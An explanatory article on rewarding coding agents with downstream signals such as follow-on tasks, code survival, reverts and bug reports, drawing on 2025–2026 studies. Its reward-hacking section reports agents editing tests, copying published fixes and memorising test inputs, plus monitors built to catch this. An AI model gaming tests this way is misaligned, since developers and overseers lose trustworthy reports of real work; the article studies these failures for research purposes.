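# Delayed and downstream signals as reward for coding agents

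## How coding agents are rewarded and which costs arrive after the reward

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the files and recorded history of a software project), edits files and runs commands to complete a task from a developer, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Much of the skill of current agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program gives the result a numeric score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For coding agents, the reward nearly always comes from running tests when the agent declares the task finished.

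A change can stay in a codebase for years while other work comes to depend on it, and some of its faults appear only then. Several researchers therefore propose judging or training coding agents on what happens to their changes afterwards.

### From a repository change to a reward

A training task is often built from a change that a human developer made. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes this procedure for the open-weight model Beam. An agent takes the repository from just before the change, works out how to install and run it, and writes a verifier, a script that runs the relevant tests. Reflection then checks that the verifier fails on the old code and passes with the developer's change. The tests that go from failing to passing are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check for the requested behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests succeed on both versions and check that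 existing behaviour still works.

The model in training gets the old code and a written request. It does not get the tests for the new behaviour, so it has to decide for itself what to check.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, set out an unusually plain version of the whole recipe. They trained an open-weight model on 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of them repository tasks of this kind, with the reward

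$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all pass-to-pass tests pass}] \times \frac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{requested checks in total}}$$

An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns a reward of 0.25, but one that satisfies all 12 and breaks one of 100 existing tests earns 0. Other teams give no partial credit. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if the final change passes the test suite and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for very long attempts.

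Mehta's team has the model attempt each task eight times and computes an advantage for each attempt. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the mean of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. The update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. One pass through the 1,700 tasks raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features in existing repositories, from 31.0% to 43.4%.

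*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the rewards into five types: execution (compiling and testing), test coverage, similarity to a reference answer, success at retrieval, and learned preference. For fixing issues in a repository, it recommends execution as the main reward wherever tests exist. None of the five types, as the survey defines them, depends on what happens to the code after a project accepts it.

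### An invented example: the payment client

Suppose an online shop has a payment client, a module that sends charges to an outside payment provider. The provider sometimes responds too slowly, so the shop asks a coding agent to make the client retry a timed-out charge up to twice.

The agent writes a retry loop that sends the same reference number each time, so the provider will not charge twice for one order. But when the third try also times out, the new code discards the timeout error and returns an empty result. The old code raised the error, and the rest of the shop's code relied on that error to mark the order as pending. The hidden tests simulate a provider that fails once and then recovers, and the existing tests cover ordinary payments, so all the tests pass and the reward is 1.

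In week 2, a follow-on task (a later task in the same codebase whose starting point includes the earlier change) asks for an alert to staff whenever a charge times out for good. The new code relies on a timeout error that never reaches it, and the task fails. In week 5, a customer reports that she has paid twice. The provider had taken her money but responded late, and the shop treated the empty result as "no charge made" and asked her to pay again. In week 9, the provider slows down for a whole afternoon. The retries triple the traffic, no alarm sounds because no timeout error surfaces, and the checkout goes down. The engineers then revert the change, restoring the earlier code.

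*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared agent and human versions of the same functions and found cases of an ordinary fault it categorizes as "silent fallback", in which the agent's code returned an empty default where the human's raised an error. It is less clear how often such faults add up to a real maintenance burden. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 changes by agents and matched humans for 90 days and found that none of five commercial agents imposed a higher maintenance burden per line than the humans did.

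Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut in today's code creates for whoever changes that code later. The part that concerns coding agents most is code debt, where code passes its tests but is hard to build on. The failure in week 2 is code debt, while the double charge and the outage are defects that the tests missed.

### Episode, return and horizon

An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which a training process adds up reward before updating the model. For a coding agent, it runs from the request to the submission. In Golubev and colleagues' setup, a "submit" command ends it. An episode can outlast the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the repository persists when a new conversation replaces the old one, and the episode ends only when the agent prints a fixed phrase.

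The quantity that training tries to increase is the return, the sum of discounted rewards over the episode:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_t$$

Here $t$ counts the agent's actions, $T$ is the number of actions in the episode, $r_t$ is the reward for action $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Golubev's team includes $\gamma$ in its formal description of the problem but adds up the rewards without discounting them, which amounts to $\gamma = 1$. Every reward before the last action is zero, so the sum equals the last reward, which is the test result.

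The horizon is how long after an action a reward can arrive and still train that action. Discounting shortens the horizon gradually, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 1,000 actions away keeps about 0.004% of its value. The end of the episode cuts the horizon off completely, because the sum of rewards leaves out whatever happens after action $T-1$, at any value of $\gamma$.

Suppose eight attempts at the payment task produce three failures and five passes. Four of the passing attempts raise the error after the third timeout, and one discards it. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each failure has an advantage of about −1.29 and each pass about +0.77. The attempt that will bring down the checkout in week 9 gets the same advantage as the four sound ones. These figures would be the same whether the outage cost a hundred dollars or ten million, because the update depends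 on the outcome only through the eight rewards, and none of them includes that cost. A pass/fail reward cannot rank solutions that all pass, and *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) starts from this problem.

These costs also take much longer to appear than a training attempt lasts. In Beam's training, the median attempt took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% of attempts took more than an hour, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The whole reinforcement-learning run, with more than 100 million attempts, lasted four weeks. Weeks 5 and 9 of the payment example would come after the run had ended.

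In training, most later costs never occur, because each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project. The sandboxed shop has no customers and no week 2. Anyone who wants to train on these costs has to construct them, for instance by setting a follow-on task in the same sandbox, or collect them from agents working in real projects.

Training on tests can also reduce later problems, because habits that help an agent pass hidden tests can prevent trouble afterwards. Mehta and colleagues looked at tasks that only the trained model solved and compared its runs with those from before training. The trained model based its tests on the requirement instead of on the code it had just written, and it kept track of what had to go on working. An agent with those habits might well have tested what happens when a provider never answers. The designers could also have written a pass-to-pass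 test for the timeout error, and the careless attempt would then have received zero reward. Such a test takes little effort and penalizes the fault within the episode, but somebody has to foresee the fault, so the case for using later outcomes rests on the faults that nobody foresaw.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. It is possible because tests never fully capture what the user wants. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the repository, so a change gets the same reward whether the agent debugged the code or found the published fix online. The team also recorded agents editing the tests and searching the project's history for the answer.

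These shortcuts can make up a large part of apparent success. Across three benchmarks, 28.57% of one Qwen model's attempts both passed the tests and used a shortcut the team was watching for. When the team trained with a monitor that penalised such shortcuts, that share fell to 0.56%, and the share that passed without any shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Reflection used a similar defence for Beam. A second model judged the changes that had passed, and any it flagged lost their reward for correctness. The company had to revise the judge's instructions during the run as Beam found new hacks.

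*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's results on two test suites. The agent can see and run the first suite, which tests each feature separately. The second is held out and tests the same features in combination. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table that had memorised the test inputs. The gap is an imperfect measure because it also includes failures that involve no hacking. Weaker models show larger gaps, as one would expect if they could not get the features to work together.

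By this definition, the payment client is not a case of reward hacking. The agent earned its reward with retries that work, and discarding the error did not affect its score. This problem and reward hacking need different fixes, because a monitor that checks how an agent reaches its result would not flag the payment change.

### The proposal in its two forms

The proposal is to add downstream signals to the reward. These are measurements of a change taken after the project has accepted it, such as a revert, a bug report or the outcome of the next task. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) makes the strong claim that the decisive measure of a coding agent is the burden its output places on the project over time, and that getting a change accepted is weak evidence of the agent's quality.

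One form of the proposal uses later outcomes only for evaluation, to rank agents without changing their parameters. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) observes that the standard evaluation starts every task from code by the project's own developers and judges the result only by that task's tests, so agents never have to build on their own earlier code. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. The strongest of nine models completed the entire chain in 18.5% of its attempts.

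The other form concerns training, where the later outcome becomes part of the reward and changes what the agent learns. For the payment client, with a discount per week and invented costs $c_2 = 0.3$, $c_5 = 0.3$ and $c_9 = 0.5$ for the three events, the return becomes

$$G' = 1 - \gamma^{2} c_2 - \gamma^{5} c_5 - \gamma^{9} c_9$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$ this comes to about 0.18. The average over the eight attempts is now 0.52, so the careless attempt falls below it and its advantage turns negative. Training would make the discarded error less likely, although no test checked for it. The Qwen Team did a modest version of this in *The Verification Horizon*, training on signals from engineers' working sessions with a coding assistant, including replies such as "no, revert it".

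A flawed signal used in evaluation ranks agents in the wrong order, but people can notice the flaw and discount the signal. When the same signal is used in training, agents can learn to exploit the flaw. For example, an agent rewarded for its code staying in place could learn to write code that people are afraid to remove.

The calculation of $G'$ also assumes that someone can trace the outage to this change and can wait nine weeks for the number. Current practice strongly favors rewards without noise. Reflection defines good training tasks as "tasks that have zero noise in their rewards", and Golubev and colleagues ran each candidate task's tests 50 times and discarded the tasks whose results varied, a filter that would exclude customer complaints.

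## The later signals, what each measures and what each misses

In the payment example, one discarded error led to a failed task, a complaint, an outage and a revert. Most faults leave less evidence, and any of these events can also follow a sound change. A later signal is useful as a measure of an agent's work only to the extent that it distinguishes faulty changes from sound ones.

Most of the field evidence comes from GitHub, a website where projects keep their code. A developer or an agent proposes a set of changes by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the main code if they accept it. Each saved step in the project's history is a commit. Several of the studies below use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests labeled with the agent that opened each one. The data ends in August 2025, so the results come from agents more than a year older than those of late 2026.

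### Follow-on task success

Follow-on task success measures whether a follow-on task passes its tests. A pass is meant to show that the earlier change left little code debt. An evaluator doesn't have to wait for the result, because the second task can start right after the first, as in the controlled comparison by Patel and colleagues.

In a live project, this signal arrives only after someone needs to change nearby code, which usually happens soon. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 2,794 merged pull requests from AIDev until the end of 2025, which gave each at least five months. Later commits touched 84.2% of the source files that agents had changed and 88.2% of those that humans had changed. Among the files touched again, the median wait was about ten days. But few of those commits will have come with a test that gives a clear pass or fail, so this signal is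 much rarer than the later changes it depends on.

Suppose the shop's request in week 2 had been to translate the error messages on the payment page. That task would have passed whether or not the retry code was sound. A strong agent might also have noticed and fixed the missing timeout error, and the careless change would then have scored as well as a careful one. Failures are ambiguous too, since some tasks are hard from any starting point. A single result is therefore difficult to interpret without running the same task on another version of the earlier code.

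### Code survival and churn

Code survival is the share of lines from a change that are still present later. Most field studies count an edited line as gone, so in practice they measure the share that nobody has modified. Survival is used as a proxy for the project's continuing acceptance of the code.

Calculating it takes some care, because a study that ends today has watched last month's lines for only a month. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

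$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of lines that change on day $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were unmodified and still under observation just before. Suppose a study tracks 100 lines and 10 of them change on day 5. Observation of another 30 ends on day 20, because their pull requests merged only 20 days before the study ended. On day 30, 12 of the remaining 60 change. Estimated survival at 30 days is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting the 30 lines with incomplete observation as unchanged would have given 78%.

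Churn is the amount of recent code that gets reworked, and researchers define it in incompatible ways. GitClear, a company that analyses code histories, uses the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the later change in a commit's files is new or rewritten lines. *Not All Agents Are Equal* counts the commits that touch a pull request's most-changed file within 90 days, per 100 lines that the pull request changed.

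The way churn is measured can reverse a result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stands out for high churn in Popescu's data but has the lowest of any group in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3 for humans. Much of the second result comes from dividing by lines changed. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52, while the raw number of follow-up commits differed negligibly.

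Dead code can score well on survival because nobody opens the file. Suppose the shop moves to the provider's own payment library and nobody deletes the old client. Every line of the old client survives, including the one that discards the error. Good code often changes because people are using it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, classified 5,300 commits that modified the lines in their dataset. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated that about one in four fixed a defect, for agent and human code alike. The others extended working code, tidied it or adapted it to something new. Short-lived code can also be a success. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents make it easy to build several prototypes and throw most of them away.

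### How long agent-written code lasts

Popescu and colleagues collected nearly 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025 and sampled 1,560 commits from the merged ones for each of five agents and for humans. They then measured the share of commits that still had every added line intact after three days, one week and three weeks. Humans had a higher share than every agent at all three points, with nearly half of their commits intact at three days. The differences were small. Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two groups do not differ, was between −0.05 and −0.14.

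Two features of the design make this weak evidence that agents write less durable code. Measurement starts at the agent's first commit, before any review, so a revision that a reviewer requests can count as a loss. The study also compares code from different projects. Depending on the agent, 52% to 76% of pull requests were in repositories with no stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), compared with 41% for humans. The team balanced its sample by popularity, but that doesn't remove other differences between a personal experiment and an established library.

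Studies that compare agents and humans within the same repository find little sign of the gap. They usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agent lines that have not yet been modified get changed, divided by the same rate for human lines. A value above 1 means agent lines change sooner. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* followed the lines added to 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found a ratio of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93). By the end of 2025, later commits had modified 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines. Agent and human lines changed at about the same rate in the first two weeks, and the difference built up afterwards.

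The hazard ratio of 0.83 gives every pull request equal weight. The paper shows why weighting matters with an example of 100 pull requests, in which one adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later and the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody touches. In that case 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. When the team gave each line equal weight instead, the hazard ratio rose to 0.91 and was no longer distinguishable from 1.

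In the later paper, Rahman and colleagues ran the comparison in 88 ways, varying choices such as how they tracked lines and estimated uncertainty. They analyzed Devin, which developers use to delegate whole tasks, separately from four agents that work under closer supervision. For the supervised agents, agent code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 versions of the comparison, 19 showed no difference, and in one it changed sooner. For Devin, 40 of 44 versions showed no difference, but this is weak evidence because, within shared repositories, the researchers could only have detected a gap of about threefold or more.

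They also applied a version of Popescu's design to their own data. Claude Code and Devin again did worse than humans after three weeks, but OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot did better. Within the same repositories, only Copilot's code differed from human code, and it lasted longer. On balance, the field data from 2025 and early 2026 do not support the idea that projects quickly discard agent code.

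Projects differ from one another much more than agents differ from humans. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, almost all of the variation in the hazard ratio between repositories came from real differences, not sampling noise. The modification rate of agent code relative to human code was roughly 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a repository merged without review. A survival score would therefore partly reflect the project an agent worked in.

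### Reverts

A revert is the signal closest to a direct judgment of a change, since somebody has decided that the project is better off without it. Reverts also often leave a recognisable commit message. *Not All Agents Are Equal* searched for such messages in the commits that touched each pull request's most-changed file during the 90 days after the merge, and found them for 11.5% of human pull requests. This method can overcount, because the message may refer to another change to the same file, and it misses bad code that developers rewrite without reverting.

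The table shows these revert rates alongside two survival measures from the later paper by Rahman and colleagues. The two studies select pull requests from AIDev differently, so their samples differ.

| Author | Pull requests reverted within 90 days | Lines intact after 3 weeks, all projects pooled | Hazard ratio against humans in the same repositories (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 93.2% | 0.83 (0.47–1.22) |
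| Copilot | 12.5% | 96.1% | 0.65 (0.46–0.95) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 77.2% | 0.38 (0.15–3.70) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 81.8% | 0.93 (0.14–1.95) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 88.6% | 1.06 (0.41–2.08) |
| Human | 11.5% | 91.7% | 1 |

The signals rank the agents differently. Copilot's lines of code lasted longest, yet projects reverted its pull requests about as often as human ones. Only the revert rates of Codex and Devin differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain, and how people use the products may partly account for those two results. Popescu and colleagues found that the median Codex pull request merged half a minute after it opened, and they suspect that many were simple or had already been reviewed elsewhere.

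Suppose the shop's agent adds payment by instalments, the code works, and a month later the finance department withdraws the offer. The engineers revert the change, and in the project's history this looks much like a revert after an outage, unless the commit message gives the reason. Many bad changes are also never reverted. After the double charge in week 5, an engineer could have restored the missing error with a one-line patch, and a revert count would have missed the faulty change.

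### Bug reports

A bug report is a message, usually in a project's issue tracker, that describes a fault in the software. Bug reports measure defects that got past the tests and reached users. A report arrives only after a user has run into the fault, recognised it as one and reported it, which took five weeks in the payment example.

Field studies of agent code mostly count bug fixes instead, because each fix is a commit that can be traced to particular lines. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines after 180 days. After adjusting for repository and file type, the rate was 51% higher for agent lines, with an interval from 6% to 116%. Fixes came fastest in the first few weeks for both groups. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which covered 218 repositories, also found more fixes after agent changes. The odds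 of a verified fix to the same file within 30 days were 1.62 times as high after an agent's pull request as after a human's.

Both results depend on deciding which commits are fixes. Rahman and colleagues applied the first study's design to their own data with two sets of labels. Labels from keyword rules gave a hazard ratio of 0.68, meaning agent lines needed fewer fixes than human lines, while labels from language models gave 1.37, meaning they needed more, but neither ratio was distinguishable from 1. Bug reports can be mislabelled too. An older study cited in the same paper found that 33.8% of the bug reports in five projects were misclassified.

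Linking a fix to a change is harder still without data on which files each one touched. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined one company's pull requests and checked whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened after 45.5% of pull requests, far too often for the earlier change to be the usual cause. The rate was 5.3 percentage points higher after AI-labelled pull requests, but the rate of opening a new feature was also 4.8 points higher, and defects should not produce extra features. The study estimated the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Authors who used AI were more active overall, with no clear sign that their activity had shifted towards bug fixes.

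User reports miss bugs that users don't notice or don't bother to report. A customer who is charged twice may never check her statement, or may notice and buy elsewhere next time. Security weaknesses often go unreported too, because nothing appears to be broken. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* reports that, in automatic scans of each commit, agent commits introduced high-severity warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line. These warnings are not confirmed flaws, but few of them would ever prompt a customer complaint.

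The number of bug reports also depends on how many people use the code. Many agent pull requests go to repositories with no stars, where the owner may be the only user. Counting reports would make the code in those repositories look good even if it had many bugs.

### Production incidents

A production incident is an unplanned failure or slowdown in software that people are using. Incidents reflect severity in a way that bug counts don't, because a misspelt label and a broken checkout each count as one bug. Operations teams often track the change failure rate, which is the share of releases that lead to a failure someone has to repair.

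An incident can occur within minutes of a release or, like the outage in week 9, only when an unusual condition arises. Open-source studies don't provide an incident rate because public repositories contain the code and its history, but seldom a log of when the services running that code went down. Companies' internal records contain that evidence, but even there most changes presumably never cause an incident.

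Suppose a television programme mentions the shop, twenty times the usual number of visitors arrive, and the database runs out of connections. An agent's new layout for the product page went live an hour earlier. Blaming the most recent release would mean blaming the layout, which had no part in the failure. The payment outage is less clear-cut. The provider's slowdown began it and the retries made it worse, so the agent's code was one of two causes. If the provider had never slowed down, the same faulty code would have had no incidents on record.

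### Maintenance cost

Maintenance cost is what people and agents later spend on changing the code, measured in hours, money, or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, which vendors charge for). It comes closest to what the owner of a codebase cares about. An older analysis by Barry Boehm, cited by Rahman and colleagues, put maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software. The cost builds up for as long as the code is in use, so there is no final figure during that time.

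A person's hours on later work are harder to record than an agent's tokens, so field studies count commits instead. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* found that when agent code made up 10 percentage points more of a repository at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. The study acknowledges that counting commits leaves out how large each fix was and how long it took to review.

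It also matters who does the work, because an hour of an engineer's time costs far more than most agent runs. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code, but in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, agents made nearly half of the changes to agent lines. The second study runs five months later and selects repositories with sustained agent activity, which may account for much of the gap.

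Code can need little maintenance because few people use it. Suppose the shop launches gift cards, hardly anybody buys one, and the only later change is a two-minute edit to remove the link from the menu. The gift-card code then appears easy to maintain, while the payment client, which every order depends on, needs laborious changes for years. Total maintenance effort therefore largely reflects how much people use a feature, and even effort per change is hard to compare unless the changes are similarly difficult.

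### The signals side by side

Survival and churn can be measured for every merged change, while the other signals depend on somebody doing, noticing or recording something. The table uses a judgement in words where no field study gives a figure.

| Signal | Typical delay | Frequency | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-on task success | None in a constructed test; in live projects, about 10 days until the next commit to the same file | More than 80% of changed files get a later commit within months, but few of those commits have a scored result | An easy task passes on bad code, and a hard one fails on good code |
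| Code survival | Any date the evaluator picks; lines that change do so after a median of about 40 days | Defined for every change; 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines modified by the end of 2025 | Forgotten code survives, and useful code gets extended |
| Churn | Two weeks to 90 days, depending on the definition | Around 8% to 12% of lines within two weeks | Cannot tell repair from harmless rework or a discarded prototype |
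| Reverts | Field counts stop at 90 days | 6% to 15% of merged pull requests, depending on the author | Business decisions count as failures, and quiet repairs go uncounted |
| Bug reports | Weeks or longer; bug fixes come fastest in the first few weeks | Bug fixes reach 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days; reports themselves are uncounted | Faults that nobody notices or reports |
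| Production incidents | Minutes to months | No open-source figure; probably rare | Outages with outside causes, and faults that never meet their trigger |
| Maintenance cost | Builds up for as long as the code is in use | Almost every change that stays in use | Abandoned features look cheap |

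## What follow-on tasks show about agent-written code

To isolate the effect of earlier code on a follow-on task, researchers run the task twice with the same agent, instructions and tests, once starting from human-written code and once from agent-written code. The task's difficulty affects both runs, so the difference in success rates measures the effect of the starting code.

Pairs in which both runs succeed, or both fail, cancel out. If $b$ tasks succeed only from the agent's code, $c$ succeed only from the human's, and there are $n$ pairs in all, the estimated effect is

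$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

With 100 pairs, of which 10 succeed only from agent code and 15 only from human code, $\Delta$ is −5 percentage points.

Two 2026 experiments with this design both found that agents do about five points worse when they build on agent-written code, but their explanations conflict.

### CodeThread: two versions that pass the same tests

Patel and colleagues start from existing benchmarks, in which each task consists of a written issue, a repository, a human fix and tests. Their procedure, CodeThread, adds a step before the issue. It deletes the bodies of certain functions but keeps their names and parameters. A language model then writes a request to restore the missing code, and the agent carries it out. The follow-on task is the benchmark's original issue, which the agent attempts once on top of its own restored functions and once on top of the original human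 ones.

The comparison is fair only if both versions of the functions do the same thing, so the team kept an agent's version only if it passed all the existing tests. It also had to fail the tests for the follow-on issue, because a version that had already fixed the issue by accident would have had a head start. The request leaves little room for a different design. The paper's sample lists the arguments, the exceptions to raise, the edge cases and four numbered implementation steps.

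The 1,377 tasks come from four benchmarks and cover 78 repositories and ten programming languages. Four models each made one attempt from each starting point. The table gives the percentage-point change in success rate when the agent built on its own code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks on which all four models passed the filter. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does.

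| Follow-on task | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 210 | −7.62 | +0.48 | −3.81 | −5.24 | −4.05 |
| New feature | 104 | −2.88 | −2.88 | −15.38 | −3.85 | −6.25 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −7.14 | +2.86 | −15.71 | −12.86 | −8.21 |
| Feature and refactoring | 22 | −4.55 | 0.00 | −18.18 | −4.55 | −6.82 |

When the results are grouped by benchmark instead of task type, the largest gap is GLM's 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks need longer edits across several files. GPT-5's gap on FeatBench, a set of feature requests, is 12.5 points, but it was measured on 16 tasks, so it is a difference of two tasks.

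Each model also ran tasks outside the shared set. Over all of these runs, about 2,500 pairs, agents solved 53% of follow-on tasks when starting from human code and 48% when starting from their own. The two starting points gave different outcomes in 454 pairs, and in 292 of those (64.3%) the agent succeeded only when starting from human code. If authorship made no difference, that count would be about 227, give or take 21. The true margin of error is somewhat wider because the same tasks recur across models, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

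### What predicted the failures in CodeThread

Patel's team then looked for features that predict which side wins when the outcomes differ. They fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

$p$ is the probability that only the human version led to success, and $x_k$ are the measured features, along with adjustments for model and benchmark. Raising feature $k$ by one unit multiplies the odds by the odds ratio $e^{\beta_k}$. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

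Eight of the twelve features came from four static quality metrics, which a program computes from the code's text without running it. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and cognitive complexity penalises nested conditions. Halstead volume reflects the number of operators and operands, and the fourth metric counts executable lines. The team measured how much the two versions differed on each metric after the first step and after the second. None of the first-step differences predicted the outcome, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03 and intervals that all contain 1.

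When the agent's first step changed input checking or error handling, the odds that only the human version worked were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). These changes include extra checks that reject an input, exceptions that the code raises or catches differently, and silent fallbacks like the empty result in the payment client. A language model labelled the changes, and a human audit confirmed 48 of 50 labels. With a different labelling model, the odds were 1.70 times as high.

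The two other significant predictors are less informative about the agent's first change. One controls for how easy the task was. The other is the number of extra lines the agent wrote during the follow-on step, which is known only after that step ends.

Error handling explains only part of the gap. In 262 cases, only the human version led to success and the agent's first step had changed some behaviour. The change was still in place after the follow-on step in 86% of these cases, but a judge model could trace the failing test to the change in only 54 (20.6%). The cause of most of the other failures is unknown.

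The design may also favour human code. The developers who wrote the follow-on tests could see the original functions, so a test might check for the exact exception that the original raised. An agent's version that raises a different but reasonable exception would fail such a test without being worse code. If a project had only the agent's version, people would write the next tests to fit it.

### SWE-Maintain: sequences of three real tasks

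*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* applies the paired design to real project history. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences from 50 Python repositories, each with three maintenance tasks in their original order. Each task has tests that the agent never sees.

The researchers first replayed the developers' own patches in order. A sequence qualified only if, after each patch, the code passed the tests for that task and all earlier tasks. They retired a test when a later developer change deliberately redefined the behaviour it checked. Since the human history passes every accumulated test, any earlier test that fails in the agent's history must fail because of something the agent did or didn't do.

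An agent then attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code produced by its own earlier changes. Each task starts in a fresh conversation, so only the repository carries over. The researchers tested all ten combinations of five coding systems and two models, which gave 1,996 pairs.

In all ten combinations, agents solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own history, by 5.6 points on average (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third. Both runs start from identical code at the first task, so any difference there is due to chance. That difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so random variation does not explain the later losses.

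When a run also had to pass the tests of all earlier tasks, the gap widened to 14.0 points. To find the source of the gap, the researchers split the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed an earlier test when the new task began.

| State of the agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests so far pass, from human code | All tests so far pass, from agent code | Difference (points) | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
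|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two-thirds of the starting points contained an inherited test failure, meaning that a test of earlier behaviour already failed before the new task began. Once the researchers set these aside, no measurable disadvantage remained. They removed a few more pairs in the last row because an earlier agent change sometimes already implements part of the next task, which would have made the agent's code look better than it was.

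In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures. The recorded output was not enough to classify the rest.

In one case, an agent repeated its own bug in a follow-on task. It first had to add a helper that reads a patch from a string, but its code dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make the main constructor accept strings too. The agent solved this when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied the line-splitting logic into the constructor and failed again.

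Part of the 14-point gap comes from how the benchmark counts success. A run that inherits a failing test counts as a failure unless the agent repairs a fault that nobody has mentioned and no visible test reveals. In most projects, the tests for an accepted change are in the repository, where the next agent can run them, so the 1.9% recovery rate is probably lower than it would be in practice. Scoring only the new task avoids this problem, and it still shows a loss of 4.4 points when the inherited failures consist only of wrong results.

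The benchmark is also small. The median repository has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines in one file. Three tasks are too few to show whether the effect keeps growing. Each agent inherits only its own work, not a mix of code from people and several agents.

### Code debt or inherited test failures

CodeThread kept only first steps that pass the existing tests, so the five-point gap it reports is code debt. Nearly all of that gap arises in the kind of code that SWE-Maintain finds harmless. The two studies' designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

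| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Restore deleted functions from a detailed request | A real maintenance task, described in a median of 24 words |
| First steps that count | Only those that pass the filter | All, with a later split by test results |
| Follow-on tasks | One, dependent on the restored functions | Two, of which 55 in 200 are independent of earlier tasks |
| Size of follow-on change | Mean of 3.3 files and 6.3 functions | Median of 1 file and 17 lines |
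| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Check on chance | None built in | First task run twice from identical code |
| Cost on the new task when earlier tests pass | About 5 points | 1.1 points (95% interval from a cost of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6) |

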